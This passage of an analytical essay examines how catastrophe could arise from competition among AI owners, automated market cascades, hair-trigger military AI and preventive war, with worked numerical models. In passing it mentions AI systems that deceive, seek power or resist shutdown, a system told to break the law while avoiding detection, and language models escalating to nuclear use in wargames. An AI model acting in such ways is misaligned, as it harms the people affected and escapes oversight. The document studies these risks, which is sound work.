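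Hendrycks expects the most successful systems to be "selfish", meaning that they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. One company might tell its system never to break the law, while another tells its system only to avoid getting caught. The second system has more options, so companies that give that instruction will tend to do better. Hendrycks and colleagues also call an AI selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent systems that are harder to interpret, because this reduces people's control.

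Much of the danger in this account comes from systems that deceive people, seek power or resist being switched off. The removal test replaces these with aligned systems. It leaves in place an obedient system that cheats because its owner tells it to, and customers who knowingly buy a less interpretable system because it works better. If systems tell their owners the truth, what spreads depends on what the owners want, so without misalignment the selection argument is about competition between owners.

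### How fast a share shrinks

In the debate over the production web, a story in which automated companies crowd people out, Paul Christiano accepted that owners who care only about growth would increase their share of the economy, but he thought this would happen very slowly. In his example, the world saves 99 per cent of its income on average and one owner saves only 95 per cent. He said this owner's share of the economy would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

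A simple model gives a somewhat smaller loss. Suppose each owner's wealth grows at rate *rs*, where *s* is the fraction of income saved and *r* is the growth rate for someone who saves everything. Over a time *t*, the owner's wealth multiplies by e^(*rst*). If the wealth of average savers, who save 99% of their income, has grown 10,000-fold, the wealth of an owner who saves *s* has grown by a factor of 10,000^(*s*/0.99). Dividing that factor by 10,000 gives the owner's share of the world relative to their starting share.

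| Fraction of income saved | Wealth compared with the start | Share of the world compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (average) | 10,000 times | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900 times | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300 times | 43% |
| 50% | 105 times | 1% |
| 0% | unchanged | 0.01% |

In this model, the 95 per cent saver still has 69 per cent of the original share after the economy has grown 10,000-fold, and would not lose half of it until the economy had grown about 28 million-fold. Growing 10,000-fold takes a little over 300 years at 3 per cent a year, but would take less than 14 years if the economy doubled every year. Shares change slowly only relative to economic growth, so if AI makes the economy grow much faster, shares will also change much faster.

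Repairs could account for the difference between this result and Christiano's. Suppose that 46 of every 100 units an owner produces go on replacing worn-out machines. The average saver then has 53 units left for expansion and the 95 per cent saver has 49, so the 95 per cent saver's share does fall by half during 10,000-fold growth. The 50 per cent saver has only 4 units left and ends up twice as rich as before, instead of 105 times as rich. Anyone who saves less than 46 per cent gets poorer. The reassuring figures for generous owners therefore depend on machines wearing out slowly.

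Selection also works faster when owners differ more. Hendrycks cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation. In the model without repairs, the average saving rate rises at *r* times the wealth-weighted variance of saving rates. If owners who save 99 per cent hold half the wealth and owners who save 95 per cent hold the other half, the variance is 0.0004. If the second group instead saves 50 per cent, the variance is 0.06, and the average rises about 150 times as fast.

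Selection would therefore have little effect if a law made every owner spend about the same fraction on people. Christiano pointed out that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than the low savers would lose through slower growth. Owners might move to low-tax countries, but he expected those countries to gain on the others even more slowly, and he thought losses from seizures in war would far exceed any such gain.

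### When a smaller share does harm

The 50 per cent saver in the table has lost 99 per cent of the original share but is 105 times richer, and can buy far more medicine, housing and entertainment than before. Other people have become richer still, but that does not by itself reduce what this owner has. The owner does lose influence, though this loss may be limited, since an owner with secure property can still decide what happens on it.

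Land is different, because nobody can make much more of it. If the price of land rises as fast as total wealth, it rises 10,000-fold while the 50 per cent saver's wealth rises 105-fold. The same fraction of the saver's wealth then buys about a hundredth as much land. Someone who owns a farm can refuse to sell, but a tenant may lose the farm to a buyer who wants to cover it with solar panels, and people in cities may be unable to afford what the remaining farms grow. The same applies to energy or fresh water if machines can use as much as anyone can supply.

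People who save little could also lose what they own. Owners who hold 99 per cent of the wealth may pay for the police and write the property laws, or a richer state may take what it wants by war. Christiano thought insecure property and war between fast-growing and slow-growing blocs were the most obvious ways for this kind of competition to cause harm. But if defence takes far fewer resources than attack, even a small, slow-growing community could ignore its rivals.

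The selection argument therefore depends more on institutions than its evolutionary language suggests. A slow-growing bacterium has no property rights, so its neighbours can take its food, but a pensioner who saves nothing can live for decades beside a billionaire who reinvests everything if somebody enforces the pensioner's rights.

### What it costs to keep people

Carl Shulman argued that even civilisations racing to colonise space could care about welfare and still compete. He imagined two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people living rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand. He argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost as fast as the Locusts by waiting until they had reached the most distant accessible galaxies before devoting many resources to welfare.

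The Eudaimonians' ships would have to carry instructions to change their behaviour later. Shulman estimates that these might slow a ship by one part in a trillion, leaving the Eudaimonians a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years. Random variation in the distances between stars would matter far more. Even this small handicap would eventually be decisive in an infinite universe, but the expansion of space leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach. Error-correcting codes could also prevent the instructions from mutating as genes do.

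Hanson agreed that such a strategy was possible but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience. His reply assumes alignment, since the machines must still carry out their makers' wishes after billions of years. Another reader doubted that settlers could stop competing once they had arrived, because they might have to spend everything on defence. Shulman thought the distances between stars would make attack difficult, at least in the short run.

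People on Earth need food now, so some of the spending on them cannot be postponed. But the cost of keeping people alive need not grow with the economy. Suppose that machines do all the work and that a country spends a fixed amount on its people each year, equal to a fraction *f* of its initial annual output, and reinvests the rest. A rival starts with the same wealth and spends nothing on people. Ignoring repairs, when the rival's wealth has grown by a factor of *G*, the first country has (1 − *f*) + *f*/*G* times as much wealth as the rival. The last term soon becomes negligible, so the first country falls behind for a while and then stays at about 1 − *f* of the rival's wealth.

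The table takes present living standards to cost 70 per cent of present output, roughly the share of American output that consumers buy.

| Output when the contest starts | Fraction needed for present living standards | Eventual wealth compared with a rival that spends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Present level | 70% | 30% |
| 10 times present level | 7% | 93% |
| 100 times present level | 0.7% | 99.3% |

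The bottom row supports Christiano and Shulman. Once an economy is very rich, it can keep everyone at present living standards forever and lose less than 1 per cent of its wealth relative to a rival that lets them starve. In the top row, the generous country loses most of its relative position early. By the time the rival has grown tenfold, the generous country has only 37 per cent as much wealth.

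In his reply to Christiano, Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny. But he worried that early in a fast contest between several powers, those that cared only about power might quickly outcompete the rest and decide what happened afterwards. If so, a country could lose long before its people became cheap to support.

The advantage would be smaller between two countries that both cared about their own citizens. Suppose one keeps present living standards and its rival cuts them by half. If the contest starts at present output, the first country ends up with 46 per cent of its rival's wealth. If output has already grown tenfold, it ends up with 96 per cent. An early contest is therefore dangerous even between two such countries, but only if the one that falls behind loses something it can't get back. Otherwise it can accept a smaller share and wait until its living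 standards cost it almost nothing.

Critch also suggested that people who care about human values would find it easiest to gain influence by copying the power-maximisers or investing in them, which would help the power-maximisers spread. He drew on a suggestion by Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, that groups with shared values can coordinate better and may outcompete groups whose members disagree. Parts of rival companies that care only about production might then cooperate with each other more easily than the companies' human owners could.

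Christiano didn't see why they would. An American manufacturer that gave its best methods to Chinese competitors would help production overall, but it would lose business to a manufacturer that sold its methods instead. Competition therefore selects companies that look after their own profits, and these have to bargain with each other like anyone else. He asked Critch for a concrete example of such cooperation. Critch answered that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. But owners who care about people could make the same deal, and Critch gave no reason why the advantage of shared values would be large.

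### Whether owners who want only growth mean well

An owner who reinvests nearly everything may mean well. Shulman's Eudaimonians behave almost exactly like Locusts for billions of years because they want to help as many people as possible in the end. A government might hold down living standards for a decade to avoid falling under a rival's control. The people who go without could still reasonably ask when the sacrifice will end.

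Other owners may want growth for its own sake and give no thought to anyone outside their company. They are indifferent rather than malicious, so the removal test does not exclude them. It is no catastrophe if they merely get richer than everyone else, but if they bid up the price of farmland without considering who will go hungry, they are negligent or reckless.

It is harder to excuse an owner whose honest AI reports that a purchase will starve a million people and that feeding them would cost 0.7 per cent of the owner's income. An owner who goes ahead does not want the deaths but accepts them to save very little, so it seems strained to call that owner well-meaning. Competition becomes a weaker excuse for letting people die as keeping them alive gets cheaper. This somewhat weakens the selection argument, because the pressure on decent owners is strong mainly when people are expensive to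 support, which is likely to be early on.

Selection could still change who holds power without changing anyone's character. If one owner in a thousand is willing to let people starve, a small advantage in growth could eventually give that owner most of the world. If that willingness counts as malice, the removal test excludes such owners from the start. The remaining owners may still save at different rates, and those who save most will gain wealth relative to the others, but all of them will pay to keep people alive when they know that lives are at stake. If willingness to let people starve counts only as indifference, the owners who have it remain, and competition selects for them.

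This scenario does not require a misaligned or incompetent system. Slow selection between owners with secure property does not cause a catastrophe, however small some owners' shares become. Competition alone could cause one in a fast contest that begins while people are still expensive to support, if a country that falls behind loses its land or safety. Without rivals, owners could spend what they liked on people and lose nothing by it. Later, when support has become cheap, mass death would also require powerful owners who knowingly refuse to pay for that support. Whether this is competition or misuse depends on whether such extreme indifference counts as malice.

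## Automated systems that react to each other in markets and in war

Rivals who automate their responses to each other may have only days or minutes to see where the competition is heading, unlike owners who compete over years. In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful American hedge funds suffered record losses, although the programs that picked their investments were working as designed. These funds were already losing heavily on the Tuesday and Wednesday, even though share prices in general rose on those days.

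The funds used computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds of others to bet against, in equal amounts, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would affect them little. Because funds keep their holdings secret, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) reconstructs the week using a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better, which makes money when those moves reverse. The paper calculates the strategy's returns for a fund with positions worth twice its capital, and for one that had borrowed enough to hold positions worth eight times its capital.

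| August 2007 | Positions twice capital | Positions eight times capital |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week, including Monday | −0.43% | −1.72% |

By Thursday evening, the fund that had borrowed more had lost about a quarter of its capital. It recovered most of this on Friday if it kept all its positions, but the loss was permanent if it sold everything on Thursday night.

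Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds sold in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on mortgages. The sales lowered the prices of the shares they held, and the sellers raised the prices of shares they had bet against by buying them back to close those bets. Funds with similar positions therefore lost money on both. Many then cut their own positions, either from caution or because their lenders required it, which caused similar losses for the rest. Prices recovered once the selling stopped.

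An invented example shows why borrowing matters so much. A fund has $10 million of its own and $80 million of positions, and it loses $1 million. Its capital is now $9 million, so it has to close $8 million of positions to get back to eight times its capital. Suppose that each dollar of positions closed costs similar funds ten cents in total. They lose another $0.8 million, which makes them close $6.4 million of positions, and so on. The losses shrink each time and add up to $5 million. If the funds held only four times their capital, the total would be about $1.7 million. If they held twelve times their capital, each loss would be larger than the one before, and the selling would continue until someone else bought or the funds had nothing left to sell.

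Competition had encouraged the borrowing. As more money went into these strategies, the simulated strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38 per cent in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007. By 2007 it would have needed positions worth almost nine times its capital to earn what it had earned in 1998 with positions worth twice its capital. Khandani and Lo describe an "arms race" in which managers borrowed more to keep up their returns. They argue that an agreement to borrow less would not have lasted, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma.

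A thought experiment from the same paper suggests that better programs would not have been enough to prevent the losses. In it, many large funds buy every share with an odd identification number and bet against every share with an even one. If one fund suddenly sells, the others lose money, whether or not the strategy was any good. The losses depend on how many funds hold the same positions. The real funds' models were still flawed, because they estimated risk from past prices and so left out the risk that came from the funds' own popularity.

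Nobody has proved this account. Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's records and warned repeatedly that their evidence was indirect. In a follow-up with the same title (2008), they used records of individual trades and found signs that the selling had begun in July. They also found that market-makers, who earn money by standing ready to buy and sell, had pulled back starting on 8 August, which made prices move further. In the first paper they had assumed that some insiders already knew what had happened, but they now thought that even the people directly involved may not have seen the wider picture.

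Ignorance was therefore partly to blame. But even if every manager had known how crowded the strategy was, each would still have had a reason to keep borrowing while it was profitable and to get out before everyone else, so the week is a fairly good real example of harm that needed neither malice nor misaligned systems. It was very far from a catastrophe, though, and prices could recover afterwards, unlike people killed in a war.

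### A crash with a manipulator in it

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, and then regained much of the loss. The staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), concentrates on one large automated sale.

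At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the official report, as excerpted in TraderPlanet, the contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect its shareholdings on an unusually volatile day. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* adds that the company had made a similar sale within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with a program that took account of price and time. That time, it took five hours to sell 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold about 35,000 in less than 14 minutes.

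The program treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began rapidly selling them to each other. This raised trading volume, so the program could sell faster even though few people wanted to keep what it sold. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the finding that the E-Mini lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

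The trouble spread to individual shares, some of which traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The E-Mini stopped falling when the exchange's computers halted trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

CME, which runs the exchange, objected to the emphasis on the mutual fund company, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-Mini trading. Chilton (2010), one of the CFTC's commissioners, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", and described fear in the markets, a lack of buyers and links that carried the shock from one market to another. Apart from the careless choice of program, the crash seemed almost purely structural.

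Five years later, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the E-Mini market. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash, his program had kept large sell orders in place at prices nobody was likely to accept, so there seemed to be more sellers than there really were.

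The authorities said that this had contributed to the crash. But in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded that the state of the market and the large sale were enough to cause the crash, and that spoofing was very unlikely to have caused it. Sarao had also switched off his program minutes before the steepest part of the fall.

If they are right, removing Sarao, as in the removal test, would not have prevented the crash. But the official investigators studied this market for months and did not name him in their report. Claims that a complicated event involved no malicious actor should therefore be tentative, particularly when the evidence consists of millions of automated messages. This applies even more to a war, because there may be nobody left to investigate it.

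### Deterrence on a hair trigger

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes two versions of a short story called "Flash War". In both, two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each hopes to deter the other from attacking. In one version, each country sets its system to destroy the enemy and its allies automatically if it detects an attack. In the other, people watch the system's output, but their governments have publicly ordered them to retaliate in the same way. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

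Critch accepts that one could call this an accident and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. He argues that it also has a structural cause, because the malfunction would have done little harm if the countries had not been using huge threats to deter huge threats. In his second version, people control the launch again, but this doesn't help because they have orders to believe the machine.

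Critch's version of the story fails the removal test because it depends on a malfunction. A commenter on his post offered a version without one, in which everyone tries to do what is best for their own side. Each country's leaders have AI systems that are good at many things, and they wrongly assume that the systems are also good at military strategy. The systems recommend automatic commitments to retaliate, explain them to the leaders, and sincerely advise that they won't lead to catastrophe. When something triggers the commitments, the war moves too fast for the leaders to step in, or they decide that the systems are still their best hope.

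Carl Shulman, who had argued that honest advisers would warn governments of such dangers, found it especially implausible that leaders would completely and irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems that were so bad at making them. He expected AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk of doing so. He accepted that a failure to bargain could lead to mutual destruction, but he thought leaders should already have a rough estimate of that risk from their own systems.

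The other participant was less sure. Leaders might judge a system by its record in other fields, and they might rush to use it because of competition, before anyone had tested it properly. Governments have trusted overconfident military staffs before. Even if leaders could take back control, they might not want to during a fast war, when a pause could mean defeat.

Shulman's reply works well against the worry that leaders will hand over all control in peacetime on bad advice, but less well against the worry that they will hand over a little more in each crisis because the other side might respond faster. History offers some support for both views. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if a nuclear attack had killed its leaders, but it reportedly needed a human crew to act. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control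 decisions to use nuclear weapons. However, neither side can easily inspect the other's software to check compliance, and the agreement does not cover warning systems that only influence what people believe.

This version depends on the systems being incompetent. They were honest but wrong, and with good forecasters in their place, the leaders would learn of the danger before committing themselves.

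### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues simulated eight invented countries, all run by copies of the same model. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and lasted 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear attack.

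All five models escalated at some point, often in sudden, hard-to-predict ways. They tended to build up arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The model most prone to violence was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. These models are now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a more demanding test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model announced what it would do and separately chose what to do, so it could bluff. The options included surrender, conventional fighting and all-out nuclear war.

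At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (a smaller one meant for the battlefield) in 95 per cent of the games. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to give way. No model ever surrendered or made a concession, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. In 86 per cent of the games, at least one action was more severe than the model had intended. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

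The 95 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how often real crises would go nuclear, because Payne designed the crises to be severe, no one could die in them, and there were only 21 games. The models may also have played the sort of leader who appears in novels and war games. A comparison with people playing the same games would make the figure easier to interpret. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on many choices but differed on particular actions. The models' play also changed very little when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which suggests that the models were poor at imitating real decision-makers.

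The experiments also provide little evidence about alignment. A model that plays a ruthless president may be doing exactly what the researcher asked. Payne's models had to make decisions, whereas a general would want an adviser to give an honest forecast and warn about what might go wrong. His results are more useful as a reason to doubt that a model that can reason fluently about deterrence will also keep a crisis under control. That supports the participant who thought leaders might trust a system too much, but the results don't show what a leader would do after hearing an accurate warning.

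### From false alarm to war

Suppose two countries each have a warning system with a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of reporting an attack that isn't happening, and everyone involved knows this. Over ten years, there are about 7,300 chances for a false alarm (3,650 days for each of two systems). The chance of no false alarm is 0.9999 to the power of 7,300, or about 48 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 52 per cent.

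Whether an alarm leads to war depends on how people and machines respond to it. If each false alarm independently has a given chance of starting a war, the risk over ten years is as follows.

| Chance that a false alarm starts a war | Chance of war in ten years |
|---|---|
| Certain (automatic retaliation) | 52% |
| 1 in 10 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.07% |

A check that catches 99 out of 100 false alarms prevents as many mistaken responses as a detector that gives a hundred times fewer false alarms. During the Cold War, people often did this checking. In 1979, American computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. In 1983, a Soviet system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the report was an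 error, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles.

One reader of Critch's post argued that if there were many near misses and no nuclear war, there may be a strong pressure away from the worst outcome. This inference is reasonable but limited, because nobody would be counting near misses if one of them had ended in a full nuclear war. The pressure may also have come largely from people like Petrov, who had a few minutes to think and were willing to distrust their instruments.

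A good AI adviser could do the same calculation explicitly. Suppose that in a quiet year the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and the warning system would certainly detect it. False alarms are then about a hundred times as common as real ones, so an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. An honest adviser would tell the leaders this, and they would wait.

In a severe crisis, the chance of a real attack might be 1 in 1,000 a day, and the same alarm from the same system would then have about a 91 per cent chance of being real. The adviser would give this figure, and the evidence would support it. False alarms are no more common than before, but leaders have much more reason to believe them. The two systems may also stop being independent. If one country responds to a false alarm by moving its missiles and putting its bombers in the air, the other country's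 system will correctly detect preparations for war.

Speed matters because a government needs time to check whether a warning of attack is real. If its missiles are hidden in submarines, it can wait to see whether anything explodes and retaliate the next day, but it cannot wait if it expects to lose its weapons in the first strike. If AI makes hidden weapons easier to find, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared, governments will have less time to catch a warning system's errors.

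### Whether a known error rate is a malfunction

The same false alarm could have started the war for different reasons. The developers might have penalized the warning system in training for every attack it missed, so that it learned to report attacks its evidence did not support. That system would have been misaligned, because its operators wanted accurate reports. Alternatively, the system might have reported its evidence accurately, but its designers believed it would give a false alarm once in 10 million days when the true rate was once in 10,000. The war would then have resulted from incompetence, because the government relied on that estimate.

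In the remaining case, the system gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days, as its designers said it would. Both governments understand that this means a 52 per cent chance of at least one false alarm between them over ten years. They connect the system to their weapons anyway because they are afraid of responding too slowly, and a false alarm then occurs.

It seems better to call the false alarm a chance event in a gamble that both governments had accepted, and to blame the gamble on whatever made them accept it. The alarm could also be called a malfunction, since there would have been no war without it, but even a competent detector makes some errors. The governments had also judged the odds correctly and, like North and South, knowingly took the risk.

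That answer applies only to errors that the governments could not easily have avoided. If a second sensor or a phone call would have revealed the false alarm in time, the designers were careless to leave it out, and calling the result "structural" would understate their responsibility.

A government also seems unlikely to accept such bad odds. Its own system would cause a false alarm in about 3.6 per cent of years, so automatic retaliation would make the country safer only if it reduced the chance of a deliberate attack by more than 3.6 percentage points a year. That is a large reduction to expect from any deterrent, and an honest adviser would tell the government to keep people in charge. If the system instead gave one false alarm in 10 million days, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 27,000, and even a slight gain in deterrence could justify automatic retaliation.

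A well-advised government is therefore more likely to give up control to reliable machines than to unreliable ones. The resulting danger is smaller, with a 0.07 per cent chance of a false alarm in ten years if two countries give up control. It would be larger if more countries did so or if a crisis made each alarm set off others. This supports Shulman's view that accurate forecasts would remove most of the risk in stories like Flash War, but better forecasts cannot remove the rest, because the governments have already taken them into account.

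A war could also grow without any false alarm. Suppose two countries order their systems to deter attacks by answering each one with an attack that is 20 per cent deadlier. A stray drone kills ten people. If both systems obey, the fiftieth response kills about 91,000 people and the seventy-fifth about 8.7 million. At one response an hour, the seventy-fifth comes after a little over three days. At one a week, it comes after almost a year and a half, which gives diplomats time to try to stop the war. Critch also notes that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace, though he thinks a slow one could kill everyone too.

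As with the hedge funds, the outcome depends on whether each reaction is larger or smaller than the one before. If both countries made each attack 20 per cent less deadly than the one it answered, the whole conflict would kill about 50 people. In this example, restraint by one country would be enough. If its responses were 20 per cent weaker and its rival's 20 per cent stronger, each pair of responses would reduce the violence by 4 per cent, and the fighting would die out after about 550 deaths. An honest adviser could point this out in the first hour. The war would kill millions only if both governments still refused to hold back, or if they had given up the power to change their orders.

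Markets have a safeguard against this problem that armies lack. In 2010, a single exchange could halt trading for everyone, and traders who lost nothing by a pause had no reason to resist it. Rival armies have no common authority that can stop them both at once, and a side that pauses alone may fear an attack while it waits. Hotlines, agreed limits on automatic responses and weapons that can survive a first strike make waiting less dangerous, even if the AI on both sides is already as honest and accurate as possible.

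Critch's original Flash War and the version with sincere but mistaken advisers both depend on an incompetent system. Competition alone could cause an accidental war between well-informed governments if their weapons were vulnerable, if waiting for a human decision seemed more dangerous than relying on an automated system with a known error rate, and if they could not agree to slow down together. This could well happen between nuclear rivals, but nobody has shown that leaders with accurate advice would usually be willing to accept those conditions. The risk also looks quite different if a government attacks on purpose because it expects to fall behind.

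## Preventive war over a rival's lead in AI

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose two nuclear powers both know how to align AI. The front-runner is about a year from building a system that could find the other's missile submarines, break into its command networks and design weapons that nobody else could match. The system will do what its operators intend, and the front-runner's government plans no attack. The trailing state's own AI advisers report all of this accurately. They add that the trailing state will be defenceless against the front-runner in a year, but that a missile strike tonight could destroy the front-runner's main data centres, so the trailing state's government orders the strike.

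This government attacks deliberately, on the basis of a correct forecast, whereas the governments in Flash War mistake a false alarm for an attack. The catastrophe would be a nuclear war that grew out of the strike, not the loss of a few data centres. Both governments know this, so it is puzzling that they do not make a deal first.

### Why well-informed states fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the same puzzle. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to accept its eventual result without fighting. Fearon, a political scientist, argues that a declining state's fear of being attacked later, though often given as the reason it attacks first, does not fully explain the war. The rising state does not want a war while it is still weak and could offer concessions to prevent one, so an explanation also has to show why no offer would work.

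Suppose the two states are dividing a stake worth 100 points, which might stand for territory, trade and influence over each other's affairs. Each loses 20 points if they fight, and the winner takes the whole stake. If their chances are equal, each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 points from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than 30, such as 50 each. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyzes a similar model and finds that a satisfied state that knows all the facts always gains by conceding enough to a dissatisfied one to avoid war, because it keeps whatever the war would have destroyed.

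Fearon thinks bargaining between rational states can still fail for two main reasons. One is that each government has private information about its own strength and may get a better deal by exaggerating it. Suppose the front-runner cannot tell whether its rival would have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war or only 30 per cent. A strong rival needs 30 points to stay at peace, and a weak one needs 10. If the front-runner offers 30, it avoids war and keeps 70. If it offers 10, it keeps 90 when the rival is weak, but gets a war worth 30 when the rival is strong. A front-runner that is 80 per cent sure its rival is weak can expect 78 points from the low offer, compared with 70 from the high one, so it makes the low offer and accepts a one in five chance of war.

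AI could make such misjudgements more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. One of them may also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers have got into its systems. Alignment does not remove this problem, because an aligned system tells its own operators the truth but may still help them bluff everyone else.

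The other reason is a commitment problem, which can cause a war even if neither side has any secrets. Powell thinks uncertainty explains some wars poorly. British leaders were very unsure of Hitler's aims in 1938, but they became more willing to fight as their doubts disappeared, because they concluded that nothing they were prepared to concede would satisfy him. Fearon attributes preventive war to a commitment problem. He thinks it happens because a growing state cannot bind itself to behave well later, not simply because it is growing faster than another state.

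### A promise that would not last

Suppose two states are competing for a prize worth 100 points, and each would lose 20 points by fighting a war over it. The trailing state has a 50 per cent chance of winning today but only a 5 per cent chance after the front-runner's breakthrough. Fighting today is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 points to the trailing state. After the breakthrough, fighting would be worth 5 − 20 = −15 to the trailing state and 95 − 20 = 75 to the front-runner. The front-runner would then concede at most 25 points, because conceding more would leave it worse off than fighting. The trailing state attacks today because it expects 30 points from fighting now and at most 25 from waiting.

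War leaves the two states with 60 points between them instead of 100. The front-runner would promise its rival 40 points next year, and the rival would accept if it believed the promise. But after the breakthrough, the front-runner would get 60 points by keeping its word and could get 75 by fighting. In Powell's general account, a temporarily weak state has to promise future concessions to keep its stronger adversary from attacking, and if power shifts far and fast enough, the state that made the promises is certain to want to break them.

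Even 25 points is optimistic. The trailing state would rather get nothing than fight a war worth −15 points, so after the breakthrough the front-runner could keep everything without provoking a war.

Suppose the front-runner will later make the largest concession it would accept to avoid war. The trailing state then attacks only if the fall in its chance of winning, in percentage points, exceeds the two sides' combined cost of war as a percentage of the stake. The example meets this condition because the chance falls by 45 points and the combined cost is 40 percent. If war cost each side 25 percent of the stake, fighting now would be worth only 25 percent to the trailing state, while the front-runner would later concede up to 30 percent for peace, so they could avoid war.

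This calculation assumes that the front-runner hands nothing over before the breakthrough. It could instead make concessions in advance, but if it gives up territory worth more than 25 points, it will later gain by taking the territory back by force. It therefore needs to offer benefits that get used up, such as several years of cheap energy. Suppose the front-runner gives its rival all of the part of the stake that the two states will enjoy before the breakthrough. The trailing state can then compare the value of waiting with the value of fighting now, which is still 30 points.

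| Part of the stake handed over before the breakthrough | Value of waiting if the front-runner later pays the most it would pay for peace | Value of waiting if the front-runner later concedes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 0 |
| 1% | 26 | 1 |
| 10% | 34.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 53.5 | 30 |

The front-runner can prevent war by giving up slightly more than 5 per cent if it will be as accommodating as its own interests allow. If it will later take whatever it can, it has to give up 30 per cent in advance. It should be willing to do so, because a war now would leave it with only 30 points.

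Time is therefore as important as money. If the trailing state's chance of winning fell from 50 to 5 per cent over ten years, it would lose about 4.5 percentage points for each year it waited. The front-runner could compensate it for that loss every year, and in the early years the trailing state could still threaten to fight if the payments stopped. If the same change took three weeks, the front-runner would have hardly any benefits to hand over before it was complete. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, would leave the least time for this kind of payment. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to the period before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) and finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of the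 commitment problem.

### A front-runner that means well

Preventive war can happen even if the front-runner isn't greedy. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a rising state that would like to guarantee its rival's safety and a declining state that would like to accept, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

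Suppose the front-runner's president promises to let the trailing state keep 50 points, and means it. A president who intended to take everything would make the same promise. If a false promise is worth nothing, the trailing state does better by waiting only if it thinks the president is more than 60 per cent likely to be sincere. It also has to trust her successors. If it is 90 per cent confident in each of five presidents, and any one of them could take everything, it can be only 59 per cent confident of keeping its share.

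The trailing state's leaders may be decent people too. Suppose they value each point the other country gets at *w* of a point of their own. Fighting is then worth 30 + 30*w*. If they expect to receive 25 points after the breakthrough, waiting is worth 25 + 75*w*, which is better than fighting when *w* is greater than one ninth. If they expect to receive nothing, waiting is worth 100*w*, and they will attack unless *w* is above about 43 per cent, a threshold a government could fall below even if it cared a good deal about foreigners.

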